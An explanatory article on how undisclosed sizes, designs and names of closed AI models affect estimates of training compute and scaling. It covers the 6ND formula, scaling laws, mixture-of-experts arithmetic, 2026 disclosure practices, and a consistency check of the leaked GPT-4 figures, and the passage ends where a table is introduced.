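# Undisclosed AI model architectures and unclear model names: how they affect estimates of capability and scaling

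## What developers publish about their models, and what they withhold

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones and sell access to them under names such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. A few years ago, a developer with a new model would usually publish a paper giving its size, its internal design, and the amount of data and computing used to train it. Developers have largely stopped doing this for the leading commercial models. Analysts who want to know how fast AI systems are growing, or how much of their progress comes from scale, now have to estimate these figures.

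Most of these models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's products or programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its size and design.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. Models process and produce text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training starts with pre-training, a long phase in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons, for example by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders judge good.

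A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP in its final training run. It usually excludes the experiments that led up to that run.

For pre-training there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derived the figure of about 6N operations per token. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explained the 6 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 operations. The training program then works backwards to calculate how each parameter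 should change. This requires two sets of derivatives, each taking about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4 more.

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters (the paper mostly rounds this to 175 billion) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.05 trillion operations per token, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which is the figure Brown and colleagues published. A machine running steadily at a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this.

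N should count only the parameters that each token uses. The same appendix covers T5, an older Google model in which each token passes through only half of the network, so Brown and colleagues used 3 operations per parameter for T5 and 6 for GPT-3. Putting T5's full size into the formula would give twice the right answer. The error can be several times larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of a much larger network.

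Among other things, the formula also omits attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The omission hardly matters for GPT-3, which handled at most 2,048 tokens at once. Attention adds about 1.4% to the rest of its computation, according to the compute formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. But this share grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some current models accept a million tokens, and a network of GPT-3's shape that trained on passages of that length would use nearly seven times as much compute for attention as for everything the first formula counts. Presumably nobody trains on such long passages from start to finish, and some forms of attention need less compute, but outsiders can't tell how large the correction is for a given closed model.

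Post-training compute is also hard to estimate. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Writing an answer requires only forward passes, at roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, but developers rarely publish how many tokens their models wrote during training. So 6ND (6 × parameters × pre-training tokens) is a good estimate of pre-training compute but only a lower bound for the whole run, and how far the total exceeds it is unknown.

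### What a scaling law needs

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute. Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives it in full:

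L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments. For the 2022 study, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens.

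They then tested this on an existing model, Gopher. Their fit implied that Gopher was four times too large for its compute budget and should have been trained on four times as much text. They trained Chinchilla, a model with those proportions (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens), and found that it outperformed Gopher.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's total, although it has only 40% as many parameters. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into a model, and an even less reliable guide to how capable the model is.

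This is why a forecaster wants size, data and compute. Any two are enough to calculate the third, but one alone leaves the other two largely undetermined. Suppose OpenAI had published only GPT-3's compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The same compute could train a model of about 52 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, for which the law predicts a different loss. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter does not reliably fill in the missing figures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it, so a company that expects millions of users can save money by training one on far more text than the ratio prescribes.

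Missing figures also make good results hard to interpret. If a new model scores well but its size, data and compute are all unknown, researchers cannot use a scaling law to tell whether the cause was a larger training run, better training text or a better method.

Published parameter counts can also be hard to compare, because studies count parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the 2020 Kaplan study based its scaling law on a count that left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, while the 2022 Chinchilla study counted every parameter.

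### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper contains nearly everything needed for such an analysis. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tabulated the layers, width, batch size and learning rate of each. They named the chips (Nvidia's V100), listed the sources of text with the share of each in the training mix, and plotted loss against compute. The paper barely describes two of the five text sources, identified only as "Books1" and "Books2", but a reader could still place all eight models on a scaling curve.

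Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed much less. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model (the standard design for language models since 2017) that OpenAI pre-trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

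The GPT-4 Technical Report includes a section on scaling laws. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A similar fit, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems. These results strongly support the idea that performance follows scale. But both plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how steeply the loss falls but can't tell whether GPT-4 took ten times GPT-3's compute or a thousand times.

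Within weeks, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) showed how little those plots reveal about a model's size when it tried to estimate GPT-4's from the published curve. If GPT-4 was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and followed the 2020 scaling law, the estimate was around 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. If it was a mixture of experts, about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens looked more realistic. The estimated parameter count therefore differs fifteenfold depending on one undisclosed fact about the design. Under C ≈ 6ND, the dense estimate implies about 9,000 times GPT-3's compute, which is reason enough to doubt it. Other figures for GPT-4 leaked later that year.

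### What is public in late 2026

OpenAI's current practice is close to that of 2023. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, in a few general sentences, diverse datasets, a filtering process, and reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers. The section doesn't give the model's size, architecture or training compute.

European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the highest of three boxes for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens". The middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousandfold range. OpenAI also stated that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which suggests that it had its own full pre-training run.

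Using 10 trillion as D in the formula would be a mistake, because the form covers how much text the developer had, while D is how much the model processed. GPT-3's five sources, for example, totaled 499 billion tokens, but it trained on 300 billion. That included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. The 10 trillion total probably also mixes pre-training with post-training material, since some of the data for GPT-6 Astra dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the launch.

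Anthropic published even less about its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a release summary in the newsletter The Batch, lists their parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, is typical of what the company publishes. It has well over two hundred pages, most of them about tests of the model's behaviour and abilities. Anthropic wrote that it trained the model on a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training", but gave no quantities for any of these.

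| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | not given | undisclosed |
| Architecture | 96 layers, 12,288 units wide | not given | undisclosed |
| Text data | 300 billion tokens from five sources, in stated proportions | a stock of more than 10 trillion tokens | undisclosed at release |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | not given | not given |
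| Relation to other models | same basic design as GPT-2 | not a fine-tune of an earlier model | one model under two names |

Google has said somewhat more about design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies the model as a sparse mixture of experts, trained on Google's own TPU chips, and not a fine-tune of an earlier model. These details don't reveal the model's size, but they do rule out a dense architecture, the assumption that made the early GPT-4 estimate so high. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presented the model's successor on 13 October as Google's latest frontier model. It came with a new entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and a long safety document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In that report, the subsection on model training starts on page 8 and the next subsection on page 9, while the assessment of whether people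 could lose control of the model takes up some thirty pages.

Developers now publish a lot about how their models behave, but hardly any of the figures used in scaling laws. The European summaries have done little to change this so far. AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and counted 46 models whose summaries were missing.

Disclosure is quite different for open-weight models, even from the same company. *Gemma 4* (2026), a set of reading notes on the model card for Google's open family, reproduces a table with the size of every version. One is a dense model of 30.7 billion parameters. Another, which Google calls 26B A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters in total and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Anyone can check these figures by counting the parameters, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page offers for download under a permissive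 licence. The download shows a model's size and design, but it doesn't show the number of training tokens (D). Outsiders therefore depend on what the developer discloses to estimate D, and so compute, even when the model is open. Developers of open models do tend to disclose more, as Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported about the European summaries.

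### Size, design and identity

The term "undisclosed model" can mean that outsiders don't know a model's size or design, or can't be sure which model a name refers to. Each gap causes a different kind of error in estimates of capability and scaling.

A wrong size does the simplest damage. It enters C ≈ 6ND directly, so an analyst who doubles N also doubles the compute.

An analyst who doesn't know a model's architecture can misuse a correct parameter count without noticing. For example, someone who saw only Gemma 4 26B A4B's total of 25.2 billion parameters and assumed the model was dense would overestimate its training compute more than sixfold. Readers of Gemini 3 Pro's model card have the opposite problem. They can tell that the total and active parameter counts differ, but not by how much.

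Model names differ in how much they reveal about size. Google's label "26B A4B" gives the approximate parameter counts, 26 billion in total and 4 billion active. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that in the company's names since June 2026, the number marks a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark "durable capability tiers" that can each advance at their own pace. The announcement lists prices for "three model sizes" but does not give the sizes.

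A single name may refer to more than one model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical except for the safeguards on Fable 5, which can pass sensitive requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis left this fallback on when it ranked Fable 5 first on its index, so some of the scored answers may have come from Opus 4.8. A name can also refer to different versions of a model over time. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

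## How mixture-of-experts designs separate size from cost

In a dense model such as GPT-3, one parameter count determines both how much memory the model needs and how much arithmetic it does per token. A mixture of experts (MoE) uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its memory depends on the total count and its arithmetic on the smaller active count. The total can be more than twenty times the active count.

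### How a token passes through the experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention step but, in some or all layers, replaces the feed-forward network with many separate networks called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts to process each token.

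Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, set out the procedure for the models they trained at Amazon. Leaving out some refinements, it has four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's internal representation, a long list of numbers, by a learned matrix. This gives every expert a score.
2. The layer selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Those K experts process the token, and the others do no work on it.
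4. The layer adds up the K outputs, weighting each by its expert's share of the selected scores.

In symbols, the output for a token x is

y(x) = Σ πᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), summed over the K selected experts

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and πᵢ(x) is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and K is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. Each MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, so the same token goes through a fresh selection at every one.

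Routers can overload some experts and leave others nearly idle. Sarkar and colleagues warn that such imbalances can destabilise training and lower the "effective parameter count". They correct this by adjusting the scores after every training step to favour under-used experts. The adjustment affects which experts run but not the weights in step 4. Outsiders can't see how well a developer has solved this problem, and a published parameter total includes every expert, however little it is used.

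### Total parameters set the memory, active parameters set the compute

The simplest version of the arithmetic comes from *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025). Take a layer with m experts, of which k run for each token, and let each expert consist of two matrices with d × w parameters. Ignoring the router, the layer has

total parameters = 2mwd

active parameters = 2kwd

The number of experts, m, appears only in the total parameter count. Doubling it doubles what the developer has to store but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) likewise describes the extra compute from additional experts as negligible and the extra memory as a real drawback.

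The unused experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them. In practice a server handles many tokens at once, and they select different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for how many experts a batch of b tokens will use on average:

experts read = E × (1 − (1 − K/E)^b)

If a model routes each token to 8 of its 512 experts, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 325 experts and a batch of 256 uses about 503, assuming that routing is even across experts and independent between tokens. So a busy server reads nearly the whole model from memory at each step, but it still does about 2 operations per active parameter for each token.

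### A worked example: MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has published enough to fill in all of these numbers for one large model. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the model's headline size as 1 trillion total parameters, with 35 billion active. The exact figures for its base model are 962 billion and 34.7 billion. Its 78 layers alternate between ordinary feed-forward networks and MoE layers with 512 experts each, of which 8 run per token.

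Readers can check the count from the published dimensions. Each expert has about 47.2 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 39 MoE layers, the experts hold 942 billion parameters, or 98% of the model. The 8 experts that run in each layer total 14.7 billion parameters across all 39 layers. The remaining 20 billion or so, mostly in the attention steps and the ordinary feed-forward networks, are active for every token, which brings the active total to 34.7 billion. The share of parameters that are active (one in 28) is larger than the share of experts that run (one in 64) because part of the network isn't divided into experts.

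Microsoft AI pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6ND, with active parameters as N, gives

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A further 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which emphasised science, mathematics and code, bring this to about 7.0 × 10^24, before any reinforcement learning. A dense model with the same total size would have needed 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP for the 30 trillion tokens, 28 times as much. (The rounded headline figures give 6.3 × 10^24, 1.8 × 10^26 and a ratio of 29.)

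The memory the model needs depends on its total number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.9 terabytes, enough to fill 24 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a dense model of 34.7 billion parameters would fit on one.

Using active parameters in the formula is well supported. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared 6 × active parameters × tokens with a more detailed count of the operations in an MoE model. The two were close at every level of sparsity they examined, and the gap narrowed as models grew. They used passages of 2,048 tokens, so the result may not hold for training on very long texts.

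Everyday descriptions of size are less precise. A product page, also titled *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes this trillion-parameter model as "medium-sized". The blogger Simon Willison (2026) corrected a post about the model's size after the technical report came out.

### Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models

The Chinchilla formula predicts loss from a single parameter count and the number of training tokens. Researchers need at least one more variable for an MoE model and have tried several.

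Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts per layer, and fitted

log L = a log N_act + b log Ê + c log N_act × log Ê + d

L is the loss, N_act is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. Adding experts lowered the loss at every model size tested, but by less for larger models, and the term with c accounts for this difference. In the main experiments, each token used one full-sized expert, and every model was trained on 130 billion tokens regardless of size.

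Taken at face value, the fit implied that experts would stop being worthwhile in a large enough model. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues disputed this in 2024. They varied the length of training and how finely they divided the experts, which they called granularity. According to Abnar and colleagues, Krajewski's team found that MoE models could then beat dense ones at any compute budget, and attributed the earlier result partly to the fixed number of tokens and fixed expert size.

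Abnar and colleagues themselves, working at Apple, turned to sparsity, S, which they defined as the share of experts that stay inactive. They fitted

L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N_tot^γ) + e

where N_tot is total parameters and D is training tokens. Their training budgets ran from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP and their sparsity levels from 0 to 98%. With no limit on total size, sparser was always better for a given budget. The best models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, and the saving per token paid for training on more text. With total size fixed, there was a best level of sparsity somewhere in the middle, and for models under about 500 million parameters it was usually zero. A larger training budget favoured denser models of a given size, according to the main results and an appendix, although the paper's closing summary states the opposite.

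They counted cost only in FLOP, leaving out memory and communication between chips. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, brought memory in. From more than 280 training runs they fitted one formula for dense and MoE models together:

L = aÊ^δ N_act^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

For any given number of experts, this reduces to the Chinchilla form with different constants. With 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues also found that an MoE model can beat a dense one with the same total size and training compute. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reached the same conclusion. The MoE model uses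 less compute per token, so it can train on more tokens with the same total compute.

This advantage presumably depends on having enough fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data. The runs behind the joint formula also used only one expert per token, and every expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced, so the formula doesn't cover models with many small experts, such as MAI-Thinking-1.

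In 2025, Tian and colleagues of the Ling team proposed another law, which predicts "efficiency leverage", meaning the compute a dense model would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) summarises the law's variables as the share of experts active, their granularity and the compute budget. Microsoft AI used a similar measure to compare its own designs. Each version had 8 active experts, and the one with 256 experts in total would have needed about 19% more compute to match the one with 512, and about 35% more to match the one with 1,024. Microsoft AI chose 512 as a compromise between quality and efficiency.

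The law from Sarkar and colleagues is among the newest. It combines sparsity and granularity:

L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N_tot^γ G^η) + e

Here S is the share of *parameters* that are inactive, and G is how many times narrower each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward network. Their models had up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters and were trained only on text, with a single pass through the data. As in Apple's study, the predicted loss kept falling as models became sparser, throughout the range the data covered. A best level of sparsity appeared only once they accounted for hardware. With four servers for five days, the sparsest designs ran too inefficiently to finish the prescribed training, and a less sparse model reached a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

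Microsoft AI measured a similar tradeoff between FLOP and training time. Its alternating layout needed about 3% more compute but about 18% less training time than a design with experts in every layer, one of them always active. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a developer chose the sparsity that a FLOP-based law recommends, because the choice also depends on chips and software that the developer may not have described.

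The constants in these laws don't transfer well either. The data don't individually determine nine of the eleven constants in the Sarkar fit, because different combinations of values predict nearly the same losses. Abnar and colleagues estimated a negative λ where Sarkar and colleagues found a positive one, although their slightly different definitions of S may explain part of the disagreement. MAI-Thinking-1 has about twelve times as many parameters, both total and active, as the largest models in the Sarkar fit, so applying any of these formulas to a frontier model is a long extrapolation.

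### Why there is no standard dense equivalent

People often want to convert an MoE model into the dense model that it would match. Clark and colleagues proposed an "Effective Parameter Count" for this purpose. A simpler, informal rule takes the geometric mean of the two counts:

dense equivalent ≈ √(N_tot × N_act)

For MAI-Thinking-1, this rule gives about 183 billion. It is convenient because it needs only two numbers, but it has no derivation to explain why those two should be enough.

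The rule can be tested with the constants that Ludziejewski and colleagues published. For four MoE models from their experiments, each trained on 16 billion tokens, the table shows the dense model that would reach the same predicted loss on the same tokens, calculated from the formula.

| Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Geometric mean | Dense size with equal predicted loss | Rule too high by |
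|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 billion | 1.75 billion | 1.39 billion | 1.29 billion | 8% |
| 4 | 1.10 billion | 3.05 billion | 1.83 billion | 1.53 billion | 20% |
| 8 | 0.68 billion | 3.31 billion | 1.50 billion | 1.19 billion | 27% |
| 32 | 0.32 billion | 5.00 billion | 1.27 billion | 0.94 billion | 36% |

The rule is reasonably accurate for a rule of thumb, but its estimate is too high in every case, and the error grows with the number of experts. A typical error for this fit, 0.005 in predicted loss, would shift the dense size by about 4%. The 8% gap could therefore be noise, but the 36% gap is too large to be explained that way.

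For the model with 4 experts, the dense equivalent also grows with longer training, from about 1.37 billion parameters after 4 billion tokens to 1.55 billion after 20 billion and 1.62 billion after 80 billion. The geometric mean stays at 1.83 billion.

Expert size matters even more in the Sarkar formula. For a model with 40 billion total and 2 billion active parameters, the rule gives 8.9 billion. The formula gives a dense equivalent of about 7.4 billion if each expert is as wide as an ordinary feed-forward network, and about 12.5 billion if the experts are a quarter of that width. These exact values are unreliable because they use the formula's limit for dense models, which lies outside the range of sparsity where Sarkar and colleagues report their trends. Still, two models with the same total and active counts can differ in loss, and no formula based only on those counts can predict the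 difference.

A single MoE model may have a smaller dense equivalent for reading comprehension than for factual recall. Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same pre-training loss usually did equally well on other tasks regardless of sparsity, but that denser models did better at reading comprehension. They suspected this was because denser models do more computation per token. Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that factual recall tracks total parameters better than active ones.

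In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total size was also a better single predictor of loss than active parameters. It explained 93% of the variation in loss among the models studied, against 64% for active parameters. A formula with both counts and their interaction explained 99%. These figures come from one set of experimental models and could differ for other designs.

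### What one published number leaves open

If a developer publishes only a model's total parameter count, the compute per token remains unknown. Gemma 4 26B A4B has about 6 total parameters for every active one, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has 28. A model with 962 billion parameters and Gemma's proportions would use about 153 billion per token, more than four times as many as MAI-Thinking-1. If an analyst can't rule out a dense design, which uses every parameter for each token, the possible compute per token spans a 28-fold range.

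An **active** count is more useful for estimating compute, because it can serve as N in C ≈ 6ND, but it doesn't give the model's stored size. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, models with 81.8 million active parameters had totals ranging from 81.8 million, for the dense version, to 764.6 million. On the evidence above, the total is also more informative than the active count about loss and factual recall.

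The number of experts alone is not very informative, including the number given in leaked descriptions of GPT-4. Even knowing that 8 of 512 experts run isn't enough to convert between total and active parameter counts. Applying that fraction to MAI-Thinking-1's 962 billion total parameters gives 15 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure, because some parts of the model run for every token.

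A token count is also a poor guide to size. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens. Someone who assumed the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would infer 1.5 trillion active parameters, which is 43 times too many, and their compute estimate would be too high by the same factor. Microsoft AI typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

Even a correct active parameter count can give a wrong compute estimate. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes that equal active counts don't imply equal FLOP. Its smallest MoE model has 108 million active parameters, but 82 million of them convert tokens into numbers and back, and half of those form a lookup table that requires almost no arithmetic. In a very large model, these parameters are a small share of the active count. Reusing layers could cause a bigger error. *Scaling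 Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) covers models that pass each token through the same block of layers up to eight times. Each pass adds computation without adding parameters, so if a closed model worked this way, 6 × active parameters × tokens would underestimate its training compute, possibly by several times.

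## Leaked and rumoured details, and how well they have held up

Most parameter counts quoted for closed models come from leaks, rumours or outside guesses. The most detailed of these are about GPT-4, and writers still compare new models against them, so a claim that a new model has 10 trillion parameters often comes with a reminder that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion. OpenAI has never confirmed that number.

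### How the GPT-4 figures came out

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size. Ten days later, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) gave the size as 1 trillion parameters, in a single sentence with no attribution. The article is about Musk's break with OpenAI, and Semafor spoke to eight people familiar with the break. OpenAI declined to comment. The Decoder, a technology news site, then reported that Semafor had the parameter count from eight anonymous sources. One of the eight may well have supplied it, but Semafor did not say so.

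A different account followed in June. George Hotz, founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, told the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 has "220 billion in each head" and is "an eight-way mixture model". Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion. Hotz claimed to know only "some rough numbers on the weights" and named no source. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". He added that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud. That makes Hotz's account an industry rumour rather than his own invention, but he and Chintala could have heard it from the same person.

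The fullest account came on 10 July from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, attributed their information to "many sources". They put the detailed figures behind a paywall, and within a day readers had posted them on Twitter and Pastebin. The analyst Alan D. Thompson keeps a copy of one such thread, since deleted, on a page about the model. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, preserves these figures, all approximate:

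- 1.8 trillion parameters across 120 layers
- 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token
- 55 billion parameters for attention, which every token uses
- 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats (two passes through the text and four through the code)
- 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, from 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days

Patel and Wong also made an argument that doesn't depend on informants. A dense model has to read every parameter from memory to generate one token for one user. By their calculation, a server with eight H100 chips couldn't run a dense trillion-parameter model this way at 33 tokens per second, the speed they thought a chat service needed to suit even fast readers. But OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older A100s, so if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it had to be sparse. This supports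 the mixture-of-experts design but not the parameter count, which the argument assumes.

Nvidia showed a similar number eight months later, at its conference in March 2024, when chief executive Jensen Huang presented a slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model labelled "GPT-MoE". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) connected the model to a post by Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and OpenAI's first intern. Fan wrote that "GPT-4-1.8T parameters" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

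Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so its staff could have known GPT-4's real size, but they could also have taken the leaked figure from the internet, where it had been available since the previous summer. Fan's post fits the leaked compute figure. To perform 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, each of the 2,000 chips would have to sustain about 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second, a little over half of a Blackwell chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. But anyone with the leaked figures could have done the same calculation. The slide also doesn't show whether Hotz's 1.76 trillion or SemiAnalysis's 1.83 trillion is closer, because both round to 1.8 trillion.

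### Does the leak add up?

The SemiAnalysis figures are detailed enough to check against each other. In billions of parameters,

total = 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831

active = 2 × 111 + 55 = 277

The leaked thread rounds these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. The approximation C ≈ 6ND then gives

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which agrees with the leaked 2.15 × 10^25. If this is right, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

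Some of the smaller details are also consistent with each other. According to the thread, OpenAI trained on batches of 60 million tokens, of which each expert saw 7.5 million. With 2 of 16 experts processing each token, each expert should see an eighth of the batch on average, which is 7.5 million tokens. OpenAI also reportedly ran the finished model on clusters of 128 chips. At two bytes per parameter, 1.83 trillion parameters take up about 3.7 terabytes, or 29 gigabytes per chip, which fits even on the smaller, 40-gigabyte version of the A100.

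The thread overstates the computation needed per token by a factor of a thousand. At about 2 operations per parameter, 280 billion active parameters need 560 billion operations per token, or 0.56 TFLOP (trillion FLOP), but the thread gives 560 TFLOP. For an equally large dense model, it gives 3,700 TFLOP instead of 3.7. The mistake was already in the article by Patel and Wong, and others copied it. A training estimate based on 560 TFLOP per token would come to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times too high.

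The thread also repeats Patel and Wong's remark that OpenAI would have needed twice as many tokens to follow the Chinchilla recipe. This doesn't match their numbers. At 20 tokens per parameter, 277 billion active parameters would require 5.5 trillion tokens, and GPT-4 was supposedly trained on more than double that. All 1.83 trillion parameters would require 37 trillion tokens, nearly three times GPT-4's supposed total.

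The split between experts and attention is odder. In an ordinary Transformer layer, the feed-forward network has about twice as many parameters as the attention step, and the 111 billion parameters given for each expert are almost exactly twice the 55 billion given for attention. But according to the same thread, GPT-4 uses multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant that removes nearly half of the attention parameters. With that variant and experts of the usual width, attention would need only about 28 billion parameters. Maybe GPT-4's experts are narrower than usual, or maybe somebody worked out both figures from the shape of a standard Transformer. Using 28 billion instead of 55 billion would lower the compute estimate by only about 10%.

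The hardware figures may not be a separate check. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second, and according to the thread, OpenAI's chips achieved 32% to 36% of their rated speed. To reach 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 of these chips, OpenAI would have needed 35% over 90 days or 32% over 100 days. That is almost exactly the range in the thread, which suggests that somebody calculated the utilisation from the other numbers, and that would guarantee the agreement. At the stated price of $1 per chip-hour, 25,000 chips would cost $54 million for 90 days or $60 million for 100, slightly less than the thread's estimate of $63 million.

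The leak is mostly coherent, with one unit error and one bad inference. Someone making it up carelessly would probably have made more mistakes. It could still be a careful fabrication, since anyone with a calculator could produce numbers like these, but it's harder to see why they would have added the batch sizes and cluster layouts.

### Hotz's version and the compute it implies

Hotz and SemiAnalysis agree on GPT-4's total size to within 4%, but they describe different architectures. Many retellings treat the two accounts as a single leak. Hotz also didn't make clear how many parameters each token uses. He called GPT-4 a mixture model, but also said "They just train the same model eight times", and that OpenAI runs "16 inferences". The table applies C ≈ 6ND to several readings. It uses the SemiAnalysis figure of 13 trillion tokens throughout, because Hotz gave none.

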